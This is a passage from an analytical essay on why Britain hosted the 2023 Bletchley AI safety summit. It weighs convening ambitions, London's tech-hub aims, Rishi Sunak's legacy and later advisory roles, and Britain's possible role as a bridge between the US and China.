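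Participants at the forum discussed AI mostly as a useful tool. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Future Tech Forum Chair's Report* describes sessions on using AI to diagnose cancer earlier, take over hospital paperwork, forecast electricity demand and charge electric cars when green power is cheapest. The risks participants raised were biased training data, careless handling of personal information and a loss of public trust. The report contains nothing on severe risks from advanced AI. Officials had designed the forum as a one-off, and they passed its themes on to the OECD.

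In September 2023 Dowden, by then deputy prime minister, spoke at the UN General Assembly, where Johnson had issued his invitation four years earlier. UN News' *World must pass 'AI stress test', UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit* reports that he presented the coming meeting as an effort to pre-empt the risks of frontier AI. Britain's interest in convening other countries had hardly changed since 2021, when Dowden chaired a G7 meeting on data flows and trade documents, so something else must explain most of the shift from those subjects to AI risk.

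### Whether AI had changed too much for a fair comparison

A defender of the national-interest explanation can object that none of these cases resembles 2023. In 2018 the best language models could barely write a coherent paragraph, and few voters had heard of them. On this view, a host looking for attention chooses what people are already talking about, which was data ethics in 2018, surveillance in 2019, the pandemic in 2021 and ChatGPT in 2023. Bletchley would then fit the same pattern as the earlier meetings.

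ChatGPT's success explains why an AI summit could attract a vice-president in 2023, when the Future Tech Forum had been a meeting for digital ministers. It does less to explain why Britain chose frontier safety, because more capable AI made nearly every AI subject more topical. By the spring of 2023 people were also arguing about jobs, cheating in schools, copyright, fake images and bias, and a summit on any of these would have been in the news. Frontier safety gained more attention than the others largely because prominent scientists and company heads warned publicly that AI might cause a catastrophe, so even a purely opportunistic choice of it would have depended on those warnings.

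The March 2023 strategy is a closer comparison than anything from 2018. Ministers published it less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, when Sunak was already prime minister. Most of its section on AI covers familiar issues. A diagram shows "barriers to ethical AI", and ministers wanted international standards on algorithmic bias, the diversity of the AI workforce, safety and privacy. But the UK Government also promised a "proactive approach to AI safety and existential risks", and warned that general AI systems would bring challenges well beyond those of existing technology. The last of its five international priorities for AI was to start "an inclusive international dialogue" on current and future risks, with general AI systems as the example.

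This passage supports the national-interest explanation because it shows that ministers had linked their wish to lead with the dangers of advanced AI two months before the extinction statement. Rachovitsa treats Britain's later role in AI safety as consistent with the strategy. But a wish to convene does not by itself explain why the strategy mentions existential risks. The most likely reason is that somebody in or near government already took them seriously. If so, the strategy does not show what national interest alone would produce. Frontier safety was also only one of many items on the ministers' list in March. They gave the dialogue no date, venue or budget, and the forums they named for AI were existing ones such as the OECD, the Council of Europe and the UN.

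A defender of this explanation might also apply the Lords committee's reasoning to 2023. The committee chose ethics because no other country had claimed it. By 2023 several international bodies were working on AI ethics, so a government looking for an unclaimed role could have settled on frontier safety. But this argument depends on which roles were unclaimed in 2023 rather than on Brexit, and it would apply equally to a host with no interest in convening for its own sake.

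### How much the motive predicts

Given Britain's wish to convene, a summit was fairly predictable. Between 2018 and 2023 British governments ignored one proposed technology summit, announced another that never met as planned, and held a forum that few people outside the field noticed. They kept returning to the idea, but usually produced something small. ChatGPT then greatly increased the benefits of hosting, and no rival was competing for the role. It therefore seems more likely than not that Britain would have held some high-level international meeting on AI by the end of 2024, whatever its ministers thought about catastrophic risk.

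The motive predicts the subject poorly. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough starting figure for the chance of an outcome after a short run of earlier trials:

estimated chance = (times it happened + 1) / (number of trials + 2)

Britain's earlier plans and gatherings provide four trials: the Lords proposal, Johnson's invitation, the G7 technology ministers' meeting and the Future Tech Forum. None of them was about severe risk from advanced AI, so the estimate is 1/6, or about 0.17. Britain committed to the forum as part of its G7 presidency, and if the forum and the ministers' meeting are counted as one trial, the estimate is 1/5. Only the Lords proposal was wholly about AI, and if it is the only trial counted, the estimate is 1/3.

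These figures are crude, and they describe what an observer should have expected in 2022, before ChatGPT. Later events surely raised the chance, but the convening motive was much the same before and after, so it cannot explain the increase. If anything, a host that mainly wanted high attendance had reason to prefer a broader subject. Gill reported complaints about the summit's "narrow cast list" and its "doom-laden focus", and Martin expected countries such as Nigeria, Brazil and India to resist what risked looking like an Anglo-American discussion. The motive also gave little reason to expect an invitation to China, since Britain had held its 2021 meetings with fellow democracies and ministers had offered the world "a liberal alternative to authoritarianism" in the March strategy.

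## London as a technology hub

Another possible motive for the summit, the hub motive, was to get AI companies to start, expand or open offices in Britain, above all in London, so that they would hire people, invest and pay taxes there. The economy was weak when Sunak became prime minister in October 2022. Ritchie and colleagues cite the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official fiscal forecaster, on slow productivity growth, stagnant business investment and persistent inflation. Sunak hoped to get growth from technology by cutting regulation and spending more on innovation.

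### What London could offer

London's best-known AI company was DeepMind, founded there in 2010 and bought by Google in 2014. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI team to form Google DeepMind, and put Demis Hassabis, a Briton, in charge. In March 2023 ministers said that Britain had a third of Europe's AI companies, twice as many as any other European country. In June Sunak said that Britain had produced 134 "unicorns" (start-ups worth at least a billion dollars) in ten years, that it had four of the world's top ten universities, and that its technology companies raised more money than those of France and Germany combined. By November officials put the annual revenue of AI companies in Britain at over £10 billion. The £3.7 billion they had cited in June was a narrower measure, the sector's contribution to the economy.

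Britain's position in AI was fragile. The AI Now Institute, in a critical essay on British industrial policy, cites figures from March 2023 showing that Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers was 7.2 per cent with DeepMind and 1.9 per cent without it. The country had 1.4 per cent of the world's computing capacity and ranked tenth, down from third in 2005. Many British AI firms also relied on American venture capital. Ministers therefore had reason to worry that Britain would lose its position, as well as to hope of improving it.

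### What ministers did when growth came first

Boris Johnson's government published its *National AI Strategy* in September 2021 as a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". Ministers launched it during London Tech Week, an annual industry gathering, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches first national artificial intelligence strategy*. They wanted more AI discoveries to be made and sold in Britain, the greatest possible growth from AI, and the world's "most trusted and pro-innovation" system of governance. Most of their plans concerned skills, visas, data, computing power, finance and the use of AI by ordinary businesses. Their list of key actions did not include an international summit.

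Near its end, the National AI Strategy said that the government took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's but without human aims. It promised work with defence officials and researchers to prevent catastrophes, but listed this among its long-term actions and said that the "first focus" was on the effects of existing systems.

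Sunak's ministers had much the same priorities in their white paper of 29 March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. They set out five principles, including safety and fairness, but left existing regulators to apply them without new legal powers. In the foreword, Donelan wrote of an "AI superpower" and called this approach a "strong incentive" for overseas AI businesses to set up in the country. Ministers thought new rules for foundation models "premature", though they floated making developers report very large models, as an example of how monitoring might work.

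The March 2023 white paper gives existential risk as an example of the "high impact but low probability" dangers that a central government team should monitor. In the next paragraph, ministers wrote that a pro-innovation approach "involves tolerating a certain degree of risk". Ten weeks later, Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety. The weak economy, DeepMind's presence and the government's desire for growth were the same in June as in March, so the wish to make London a technology hub cannot by itself explain why ministers made extreme risk central to an international summit.

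Ministers did see one way to make money from safety. In both documents they hoped that Britain would lead in AI "assurance", which means testing and certifying AI systems for a fee, and in 2021 they pointed to the country's strength in legal and professional services. A government with this aim might well host a summit on AI safety, but it would have wanted to define safety broadly, because any bank or hospital that buys an AI system might pay someone to check it for errors, bias and leaks of private data, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models. Ministers also gave the testing of frontier models to a public body, AISI, which the AI Now Institute feared would end up providing voluntary services to large companies.

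### The speech of 12 June 2023

Five days after announcing the summit, Sunak (2023) addressed technology companies in *PM London Tech Week speech*. He began by saying that he wanted Britain to be the best country in the world in which to "start, grow, and invest in tech businesses", and he felt some urgency because growth was one of his five priorities. He argued that innovators should choose Britain because its leaders understood them. As evidence, he cited tax breaks, research spending, visas for skilled workers, easier rules for listing on the stock market, and the rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's customers in Britain.

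About halfway through the speech, after describing what AI might do for medicine and farming, Sunak turned to safety. He said that the pioneers of AI were warning of dangers ranging from threats to freedom to "the most extreme risks of all", and "that's why leading on AI also ...". The sales pitch in the first half of the speech did not depend on these warnings, but they were the only reason he gave for moving on to safety. He did not say, as he would in October, that safety would attract jobs and investment.

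Sunak then set out "our strategy for safe AI", which consisted of safety research in Britain, cooperation between countries, and the use of AI in public services. The third part was about saving teachers time on lesson plans and helping hospitals diagnose patients faster. This is adoption rather than safety, but he was evidently happy to include it in the same strategy.

Sunak said in a speech that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of the world's AI safety regulation as well as its intellectual one. A geographical home implies offices, jobs and prestige for Britain. The Independent's *Sunak to pitch UK as ‘geographical home’ of AI regulation*, based on extracts released in advance, interpreted the remark as a bid to host a global regulator, and ThePrint reported that Sunak had "pitched London as a tech hub". The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *UK's regulatory approach to AI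 continues to shift* (2023), described the speech as part of a move away from putting innovation first and towards more regulation. Sunak left room for both readings because he did not say what the rules would require.

Like most official statements, the speech is weak evidence of motive. But he was addressing founders and investors, so its passage on extreme risks is surprising and slightly favours the view that he took those risks seriously, unless he already thought safety was a selling point.

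### The investment summit at Hampton Court

A government that wanted AI business and had no fear of the technology would most likely have held an investment fair, or a conference on how companies could use AI. It would have invited investors, start-ups and potential customers, and announced deals. The wish to make London a technology hub predicts that Britain would pass no new laws on frontier AI, and it explains why ministers wanted company heads at Bletchley. But it does not explain why Britain invited a Chinese vice-minister or why the summit concentrated on biological attacks and loss of control.

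The government held a separate investment event, the Global Investment Summit, 25 days after Bletchley ended. Sunak opened it at Hampton Court Palace on 27 November 2023, and the King hosted a reception afterwards. The UK government's *Prime Minister unveils £29.5bn of investment at historic Global Investment Summit* names the heads of Blackstone, Aviva, Goldman Sachs and JP Morgan Chase among the guests.

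| | Bletchley Park | Hampton Court |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 1–2 November 2023 | 27 November 2023 |
| Guests | About 150 people from governments, AI companies, research and civil society | More than 200 chief executives and investors, with leading figures from British science, technology and the creative industries |
| Subject | Severe risks from frontier AI | Investment in technology, life sciences, infrastructure, housing and renewable energy |
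| Main results | The Bletchley Declaration, a testing plan, a scientific report and AISI | £29.5 billion in promised investment |

AI accounted for little of the money promised. Two companies, the Australian fund manager IFM and the Spanish energy company Iberdrola, promised £17 billion between them, mostly for energy and other infrastructure. Microsoft promised £2.5 billion for AI data centres and chips, and the Dutch company Yondr promised £1 billion for a data centre in Slough. These two pledges made up about 12 per cent of the total. Even with everything promised by the Ellison Institute of Technology and the drug company BioNTech, which both planned some AI work, the share is under a fifth. Many of the sums were intentions for several years ahead, so they are better evidence of what ministers wanted to advertise than of what Britain eventually received.

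The Hampton Court summit was also the second of its kind. Badenoch (2023) said in *Kemi Badenoch addresses delegates at Global Investment Summit* that the first, in 2021, had raised nearly £10 billion. Ministers therefore already had a way to court investors without Bletchley. If they had mainly wanted to attract AI companies, they could have given AI a larger place at Hampton Court at little extra cost.

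The Bletchley summit may still have helped attract the investment announced at Hampton Court by improving Britain's reputation. Officials encouraged this view by introducing Microsoft's pledge with the words "Following the success" of the AI safety summit. Microsoft is unlikely to have planned £2.5 billion of data centres in the 25 days between the two events, though it had known since June that the AI summit was coming.

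### Whether safety was good for business

Some experienced politicians thought a country could attract AI companies by leading on safety. The day after Sunak's speech, *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) proposed a national AI-testing laboratory and rules that went "well beyond existing proposals" but would appeal to start-ups more than the European Union's. Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, wanted regulation that would bring "talent and investment to the country", so the idea was not limited to Sunak's circle. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* called AISI a "new global hub" when Sunak launched it in November.

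But Blair and Hague also listed AI systems seizing "ultimate control" among the risks, so their report is not evidence of what people would recommend from economic interest alone. Beyond safety, they wanted ten times as much new public computing power as ministers had planned, programmes to recruit AI researchers, and faster use of AI in public services. They complained that Britain depended too heavily on Google DeepMind. The Economist's *How Britain can become an AI superpower* (2023) welcomed Sunak's enthusiasm that week but judged that his plans fell short.

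British business wanted a broader agenda than Bletchley's. On 26 October the CBI (2023), the country's best-known business lobby, welcomed Sunak's promise not to "rush to regulate". It also asked him to balance leadership on frontier risks with help for companies that wanted to use AI, which it estimated could add £38 billion to the economy by 2030. If Sunak had been guided mainly by British employers, he would have put adoption on the agenda. He might still have left it off if he was guided by the companies that build frontier models, since several of them were already talking publicly about severe risks.

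The best commercial argument for making frontier safety the summit's subject is that it brought Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk to Bletchley, whereas none of the executives whom officials singled out at Hampton Court ran a leading AI company. But Altman and Hassabis had already visited Downing Street in May, before the summit was announced, and Hassabis worked in London.

The summit was a risky way to advertise light regulation. Ministers had told companies in March that they planned no new laws. When Sunak warned of catastrophe in the autumn, he gave his opponents a reason to demand new laws. Ritchie and colleagues quote Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, who called Sunak an "inaction man" for describing dangers to the British way of life and then declining to act. Kyle wanted binding requirements on the companies that built the most powerful models. A host who cared only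 about reassuring those companies would have had good reason not to raise such dangers.

### What companies did before and after

OpenAI's decision to open an office in London is the most useful case because its timing is known. OpenAI (2023) announced the office, its first outside the United States, on 28 June, three weeks after Sunak announced the summit and four months before it took place, and praised London's culture and talent. The News International's *ChatGPT owner OpenAI to launch first foreign office in London* (2023) quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling the move an "opportunity to attract world-class talent", and also mentions his criticism of the European Union's proposed AI law. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens first international office in London* attributes the city's appeal to its being "In Europe, but not the EU", and so close, but not too close, to the continent's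 policymakers.

Companies do not always give their real reasons, and Altman may have known about the summit before the public did. Still, three weeks is a short time to choose a city, and London had its researchers and its position outside the European Union regardless of the summit. Altman's company may even have influenced the decision to hold the summit. He was one of the company heads who told Sunak in May that Britain could lead an international meeting, and a company with plans for London had its own reasons to want a friendly government to lead it.

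Later decisions are harder to connect with Bletchley. Osborne Clarke (2026), OpenAI's lawyers, announced in May 2026 that OpenAI had leased 88,500 square feet at King's Cross for its first dedicated London office, after deciding to make the city its largest research centre outside the United States. The lease is consistent with a lasting attraction to London's researchers, but so much had happened to OpenAI since 2023 that it is weak evidence of the two-day summit's influence. AISI attracted talent more directly, and Ritchie and colleagues mention its impressive recruits from leading AI companies. But those recruits left private companies for the civil service, which helps the government understand AI more than it helps London's technology sector grow.

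Computing power may have mattered more to AI companies than any summit. DeepMind cited access to it as one reason for selling itself to Google, and Microsoft's pledge at Hampton Court was for data centres and chips. Sunak was already spending £900 million on public computing, and a prime minister interested only in growth could have held an event about that investment.

The desire to promote London as a technology hub would make a British event on AI and business quite likely, but a summit confined to frontier safety unlikely. If Britain had held an international AI summit for economic reasons alone, there would have been perhaps a one in ten chance that ministers limited it to frontier safety. This estimate is a judgement, and it should be higher for anyone who thinks Sunak was trying to please a few American companies rather than British business as a whole.

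## Rishi Sunak's wish for a legacy

Rishi Sunak had been prime minister for a year when the summit met. Conservative MPs had chosen him after Liz Truss resigned, so he had never won a general election as leader. His party was about 18 points behind in the polls and an election was approaching, so he had good reason to want a lasting achievement. This motive concerns Sunak more than Britain, but it belongs to the national-interest explanation because it could have led him to host a summit even if he had no fear of AI.

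### Who made the claim

A week before the summit, Gill suggested that Sunak "might simply have concluded" that leading the response to AI was his best chance of a lasting legacy, and perhaps a welcome distraction from problems at home. Gill thought this could explain the haste. After the summit, Gill drew a similar conclusion from the effort put into a two-day meeting. Gill inferred both from Sunak's circumstances and hedged them.

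In *Rishi Sunak's three goals for AI summit*, an article for *The Times*, Chris Smyth wrote that Downing Street hoped talk of AI would highlight the contrast between Sunak, who was 43 and at ease with technology, and the Labour leader Keir Starmer, who was 61. Smyth, the paper's Whitehall editor, named no source but presumably talks to people in Downing Street. A prime minister might want this electoral advantage without caring about his legacy. Smyth also wrote that Sunak was "deeply immersed" in the details of large language models and saw a chance to draw the world's attention to their risks.

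A writer in the New Statesman said that week that Sunak hoped the summit would be "a defining part of his premiership", again without a source. *The Guardian*, quoted in The Week, said that regular AI summits could become one of his most lasting legacies, but this is a prediction about results and not evidence of his motive. None of these writers cites a document or an aide to show that Sunak decided to host the summit to be remembered.

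Gill called the summit "hardly likely to be a significant vote-winner", and Smyth found it hard to imagine anyone choosing a party for its protection against a "robot apocalypse". Neither cited polls, and even a poll showing widespread worry about AI would not have settled whether the summit would win votes, because people who worry about AI may still vote on prices and hospitals. Sunak seems to have known what voters cared about, since his five pledges of January 2023 concerned inflation, growth, debt, the health service and small boats crossing the Channel.

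### The policies of October 2023

Four weeks before the summit, Sunak announced three other policies at the Conservative Party conference. He cancelled the northern leg of HS2, a high-speed railway, and promised to spend the money on other transport. He proposed raising the legal age for buying tobacco by one year every year, so that nobody then aged 14 or under could ever buy it legally. He also planned to replace A-levels, the exams most English university applicants take at 18, with a broader qualification that would keep pupils studying English and maths until 18.

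Smyth grouped AI with these policies and doubted that together they gave Sunak's relaunch a unifying theme. Sunak's own theme was long-term thinking. When he spoke about AI at the Royal Society, he stood in front of the Conservative slogan "Long-term decisions for a brighter future". In an *Irish Times* article on 30 October, Sunak (2023) wrote that leaders had to "take the right long-term decisions to earn people's trust". But he had announced the summit in June, and the government had published the summit's scope in September, so he probably fitted the summit to the slogan later. He may still have wanted a legacy in June, since his party was already far behind in the polls.

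The smoking ban and the exam reform suggest that Sunak wanted lasting policies that were easy to describe, closely associated with him, and likely to bring most of their benefits long after he had left office. Frontier safety, like the smoking ban, aims to prevent deaths years later. But the harm from tobacco was beyond dispute, while the government's own discussion paper called loss of control "hotly disputed". A summit that helps prevent a disaster also leaves its host with little visible evidence of success. Gill warned that the summit would not help Sunak's legacy if he later appeared "simply to have over-reacted".

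Sunak proposed a law on tobacco but none on frontier AI. Laws are among the most durable things a prime minister can leave behind, so if he had thought only of his reputation, he might have been tempted to pass the world's first act on frontier AI. But he may not have had time, and he had other reasons to avoid regulation. The wish for a legacy does fit two results of the summit well, AISI and a regular series of summits, because both could outlast him.

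Sunak's wish for a legacy only partly explains why the summit was about frontier AI safety. A legacy has to be visible and personal, but many subjects could have provided one. AI suited Sunak because he had studied at Stanford, worked in California and liked talking about technology. But he could have promised an AI tutor for every pupil or held a summit on AI in medicine, and voters would have found either easier to understand. Frontier safety was grander because it gave him the chance to be the first leader to bring governments together against a danger that famous scientists had compared with nuclear war. Without that comparison, it would have had little of this appeal.

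Suppose Sunak had wanted an AI summit only to be remembered. If scientists had issued their warnings and he had not believed them, there might still have been a one in three chance that he would limit the summit to frontier safety. If nobody had issued them, few people would have seen the subject as a way to make a name for themselves, so the chance would have been well under one in ten, though both figures are judgements.

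### The theory that he wanted a job

Some critics thought Sunak cared more about his next job than his legacy. *Here's why Rishi Sunak is REALLY talking about the dangers of AI*, a column in The New European, accused him of "building up Brand Rishi" before voters removed him.

The theory became popular after Sunak interviewed Elon Musk on stage for about 50 minutes on the evening of 2 November, for an audience that included users of Musk's social network, X. Musk worried that humanoid robots could follow people anywhere and might turn unfriendly after a software update. "You're not selling this," Sunak replied, according to The Week's *When Rishi met Elon*. Gill found the conversation "oddly deferential". Sunak did not challenge Musk's predictions that work would become optional and that AI would replace human friendship, and he sought Musk's approval for inviting China. The London Economic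 reported that unnamed insiders called the event "the most extravagant job interview in history".

A writer in The New European wrote that this theory "doesn't quite pass the smell test", because looking too keen puts employers off and Musk was too erratic to return a favour. The writer's simpler explanation was that Sunak was a fan meeting his idol. In any case, Sunak had settled the summit's subject weeks before the interview.

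Sunak worked for AI companies after leaving office in July 2024. In *Sunak, Rishi*, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which then vetted former ministers' jobs, lists the roles on which it advised him.

| Role | Announced or taken up |
|---|---|
| Speaker, Washington Speakers Bureau | December 2024 |
| Visiting fellow, Hoover Institution at Stanford University | January 2025 |
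| Member of the World Leaders' Circle, Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford | January 2025 |
| Trustee, The Richmond Project, a charity he founded with his wife | March 2025 |
| Senior adviser, Goldman Sachs | July 2025 |
| Senior adviser, Anthropic | October 2025 |
| Senior adviser, Microsoft | October 2025 |

ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), its September letter on the Anthropic job, describes a paid, part-time role advising the company's leaders on economic and geopolitical trends. The committee told Sunak not to use privileged information from his time in government. Until July 2026, two years after he left office, he was also not to lobby the British government for Anthropic, start any contact with it on the company's behalf, or advise on bids and contracts involving the government. He said he would give his pay to The Richmond Project.

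ACOBA found "no suggestion" that Sunak had taken decisions in office in expectation of the Anthropic job. He had met Anthropic once, at a roundtable on 24 May 2023, and the company approached him only after he had stepped down as leader of the opposition. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Microsoft job reproduces government records that also list a meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind on 24 April 2023, though this may be a misdated entry for the May roundtable.

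These letters are useful but limited, because the committee relied largely on what Sunak, the companies and the Cabinet Office told it. It considered whether he had made particular decisions with these jobs in mind, but it could hardly have discovered whether he vaguely hoped in 2023 for a career in technology. It also acknowledged that some of his policies could have benefited a company like Anthropic. On the other hand, his government passed a digital markets law in 2024 that might hurt Microsoft by giving the competition regulator more power over large technology firms. A prime minister who wanted to work for such firms would have had reason to drop it.

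Sunak's later jobs are weak evidence that he hosted the summit to help his career, because he would probably have received such offers anyway. He was a former prime minister with 14 years in finance and a Stanford degree, and he left office during an AI boom. For illustration, he might have had a 0.7 chance of ending up advising an AI company if he had planned for it in 2023, and a 0.5 chance if he had not. His jobs would then be 1.4 times as likely under the career theory, which is only about one and a half decibels of evidence on Fairfield and Charman's scale. Hosting the summit may well have helped him get the jobs, but it would have done so whatever his reasons for hosting it.

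The critics also expected Sunak to leave for California. In *Rishi Sunak is giving advice to CEOs on AI* (2026), the journalist Kamal Ahmed noted that Sunak was still an MP for a rural constituency in the north of England and did most of his work in Britain.

### What he has said since leaving office

Sunak's later statements may not reflect what he believed at the time, because although he no longer has an election to win, he now has employers and a record to defend.

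In November 2025 Sunak said that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate". Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson quoted him in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* (2025) and thought his view had "softened considerably" since the summit. But he had also opposed rushing to regulate in 2023, so the change was mainly in emphasis. Eastern Eye's *India well positioned to lead AI adoption with deep talent pool* (2026) reports that in Delhi in February 2026 he urged governments to win public trust by using AI to improve services. A month later he told business leaders in Birmingham that the speed of adoption was "everything".

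Sunak still worried about AI, though often about different dangers. In *Rishi Sunak On AI*, an interview with Elliott (2026), he said he feared that AI might destroy jobs faster than it created them, a subject his summit had largely left to other forums. He also regretted not speaking to the country more about the coming change while he was prime minister.

In May 2026 Sunak discussed the summit on *Tools and Weapons*, the podcast of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, in an episode called "AI's Mythos Moment". He traced the summit to his meeting with three company heads in Downing Street, and said that some people in government had doubted that Britain could organise it in six months. Anthropic had recently restricted the release of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Sunak now thought that governments probably needed "guidelines, guardrails" for such models, and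 that an independent expert body should test them before release. He also cautioned that he was an adviser to Anthropic and could be expected to say such things.

Sunak argued for government testing of new models as prime minister in 2023 and as a paid adviser in 2026, and he opposed heavy regulation both times. This suggests that his belief in testing was sincere, although when he praises testing he also praises AISI, which he created. The evidence that he feared human extinction is weaker. In the podcast he focused on cyberattacks, and if loss of control had been his greatest fear in 2023, he would presumably have kept talking about it.

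### Whether legacy and conviction can be told apart

Sunak's behaviour in office is better evidence of his motives than his recollections. The Cabinet Office told ACOBA that he was "the main driving force" behind the summit. Its records show that OpenAI demonstrated a model to him on 13 February 2023, at a meeting about using AI in public services. They also show that he discussed AI safety with OpenAI on 8 April 2024, five months after the summit, when he had much less publicity to gain. The later discussion is slight evidence that he acted from conviction, though a prime minister who wanted the summit to be remembered would also have followed it up.

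The Independent's *Sunak risked looking like a doofus* pointed out that Sunak went ahead with the summit although many people predicted that nobody would come or agree to anything useful. Politicians who risk ridicule for a cause usually believe in it. The risk is weaker evidence of belief in Sunak's case, because he was 18 points behind in the polls and so had less to lose from a failed summit and more need of a success.

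The wish for a legacy also overlaps with sincere concern about AI. A politician who wants historians to admire him in 2050 has to guess what will matter then. Seeking a lasting reputation through a summit on AI safety therefore made sense only if Sunak thought the danger might be real, since otherwise he would have expected later generations to find the summit foolish. He could have wanted quick applause without believing this, and could reasonably have expected some from other leaders and technology companies, if not from voters.

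Sunak's wish for a legacy may therefore explain much of the effort he put into the summit, and perhaps his hurry, without fully explaining why he chose AI safety as its subject. He would have wanted to be remembered even if he had never taken the danger seriously, and his plans for tobacco and exams show that he could seek a legacy in other areas.

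## Britain as a bridge between the United States and China

Ministers ranked Britain third in AI, but it was a distant third. According to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023), British AI attracted $4.4 billion of investment in 2022, less than a third of China's figure and less than a tenth of America's. A country in that position cannot dictate terms to the two leaders, but it may still gain influence if they find it hard to talk to each other and it can host them both. This is the bridge motive, which is narrower than the wish to convene because it requires two particular countries that need help to meet.

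Singer (2024) wrote in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* that Britain was well placed to be "a bridge between Washington and Beijing". Two days before the summit, Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) asked whether Britain could mediate, and argued that China's presence would help Britain assert itself when several G7 leaders were staying away. Neither article cites an official who gave mediation as a reason for holding the summit. Singer was writing a year after the summit at Carnegie, whose staff had helped with the event.

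Britain was an odd candidate for a go-between. It had shut the Chinese company Huawei out of its 5G network, and in 2022 the heads of the British and American security services had jointly warned about China. When Sunak promoted the summit at the White House in June 2023, he presented Britain as America's partner, calling the two countries "the world's foremost democratic AI powers", as ITPro Today reported.

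### From "like-minded countries" to an invitation

The UK government's announcement of 7 June stressed the importance of "likeminded allies" and did not mention inviting China. The next day, *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak* (Devlin, 2023) reported that Downing Street had spoken only of inviting like-minded countries. Two Conservative chairs of Commons committees disagreed. Tobias Ellwood, of the defence committee, compared AI to nuclear power and wanted every country to accept the rules from the start. Alicia Kearns, of the foreign affairs committee, wanted to learn more about China's capabilities and seek common standards.

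Soon afterwards, Garfinkel and Heim's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* made a fuller case for inviting China. It drew on a workshop that their research centre, GovAI, held without government involvement. Several participants thought the summit might be the only chance to bring China into useful talks, because the OECD and the G7 would exclude it and the United Nations might move too slowly. They thought export controls on chips would probably only delay China's ability to build dangerous models, and they expected China to accept rules more readily if it had helped to write them. One participant opposed inviting China because its presence could make the summit less productive, since other guests might lose enthusiasm or speak less freely.

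Sunak gave no sign that summer of being persuaded. A Commons committee asked him whether the summit would be open to all countries, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which includes China and Russia. According to The Independent's *World ‘a long way’ from alliance on AI, Sunak says*, he replied that any such body for AI was a long way off and that talking to "like-minded countries" was a sensible start. He also told the committee people had to take the existential risk from AI seriously. On 10 August he named the official Jonathan Black and the technology investor Matt Clifford as his special representatives for the summit. A briefing published that day by the law firm Akin Gump, *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), listed China's participation among the open questions.

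The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, visited Beijing on 30 August and said that isolating China would be a mistake. Within two weeks it emerged that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for China, which he denied. Cleverly nevertheless confirmed the invitation on 19 September. In HuffPost UK's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row*, he argues that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI if it excluded a leading AI nation. A written answer of 17 October, in UK Parliament's *China* (2023), repeats this argument almost word for word and concludes that inviting China was "in our national interest". The answer uses that phrase to mean protection from biological attacks and cyberattacks, so it does not support the national-interest explanation.

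Others in the government reasoned similarly. Oliver Dowden told the Financial Times at the United Nations that there could be no "meaningful multilateralism without engaging with China". Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, said in City A.M.'s *UK minister* that having one Chinese method of ensuring safety and another for everyone else "would not be safe". PoliticsHome reported that Clifford wanted a "truly global conversation" that included countries with which Britain had "profound differences". None of them said in these remarks that Britain would gain from mediating. But if they thought so, they had good reason not to say it, since offering to mediate between America and China would have annoyed Washington and the China hawks in their own party.

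China hawks still objected to the invitation. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to him in October that she was "deeply disturbed" by it and that he should withdraw it. She argued that Beijing used AI for state control and would not keep to anything it signed (Forrest and Devlin, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*, 2023). She added that the security concerns behind the Huawei decision should have guided this one. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said that the government's stance "smells of appeasement". But Bob Seely, another critic of Beijing, called the invitation "broadly good news" because he did not want to shut China out before the conversation had begun.

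China accepted its invitation, but Sunak said on 26 October that he could not be completely certain its officials would come. Chatham House suspected that Beijing was keeping open the option to withdraw late, since the United States had tightened its controls on advanced AI chips nine days earlier.

### Wu Zhaohui at Bletchley

Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister China sent, took a position close to the British agenda when he spoke in the opening session. He called for tests based on levels of risk and said that AI must always remain "under human control", according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023).

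Henshall (2023) reports in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* that Wu Zhaohui, China's representative, defended the open release of AI models and said all nations had a right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel, an analyst at a Washington think tank, took the second remark as a reference to the American chip controls. According to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, the Chinese delegation also asked for more representation of developing countries and for help in closing the gaps between countries in AI and in the capacity to govern it. The delegation promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping had launched on 18 October, the day after the United States announced tighter chip controls. China then joined the Bletchley Declaration alongside the United States.

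On the second day Sunak chaired a smaller meeting of "like-minded" representatives. Britain did not list China among the participants, and Wu was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not* reported that his ministry said on 3 November that he had attended. The ministry declined to say why China had stayed out of that day's plan for testing models. Dowden had said beforehand that for some sessions "it might not be appropriate for China to join". Protocol may also have been a factor, because Wu was junior to the other guests.

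On the first day, American, British, European and Chinese representatives stood together on stage, which gave Sunak the picture he needed. But on the second day, when Kamala Harris attended, he left the Chinese representative, Wu, out of public view. This put unity among allies before any display of mediation, so being seen as a bridge was unlikely to have been the government's main aim.

### Whether Washington wanted a bridge

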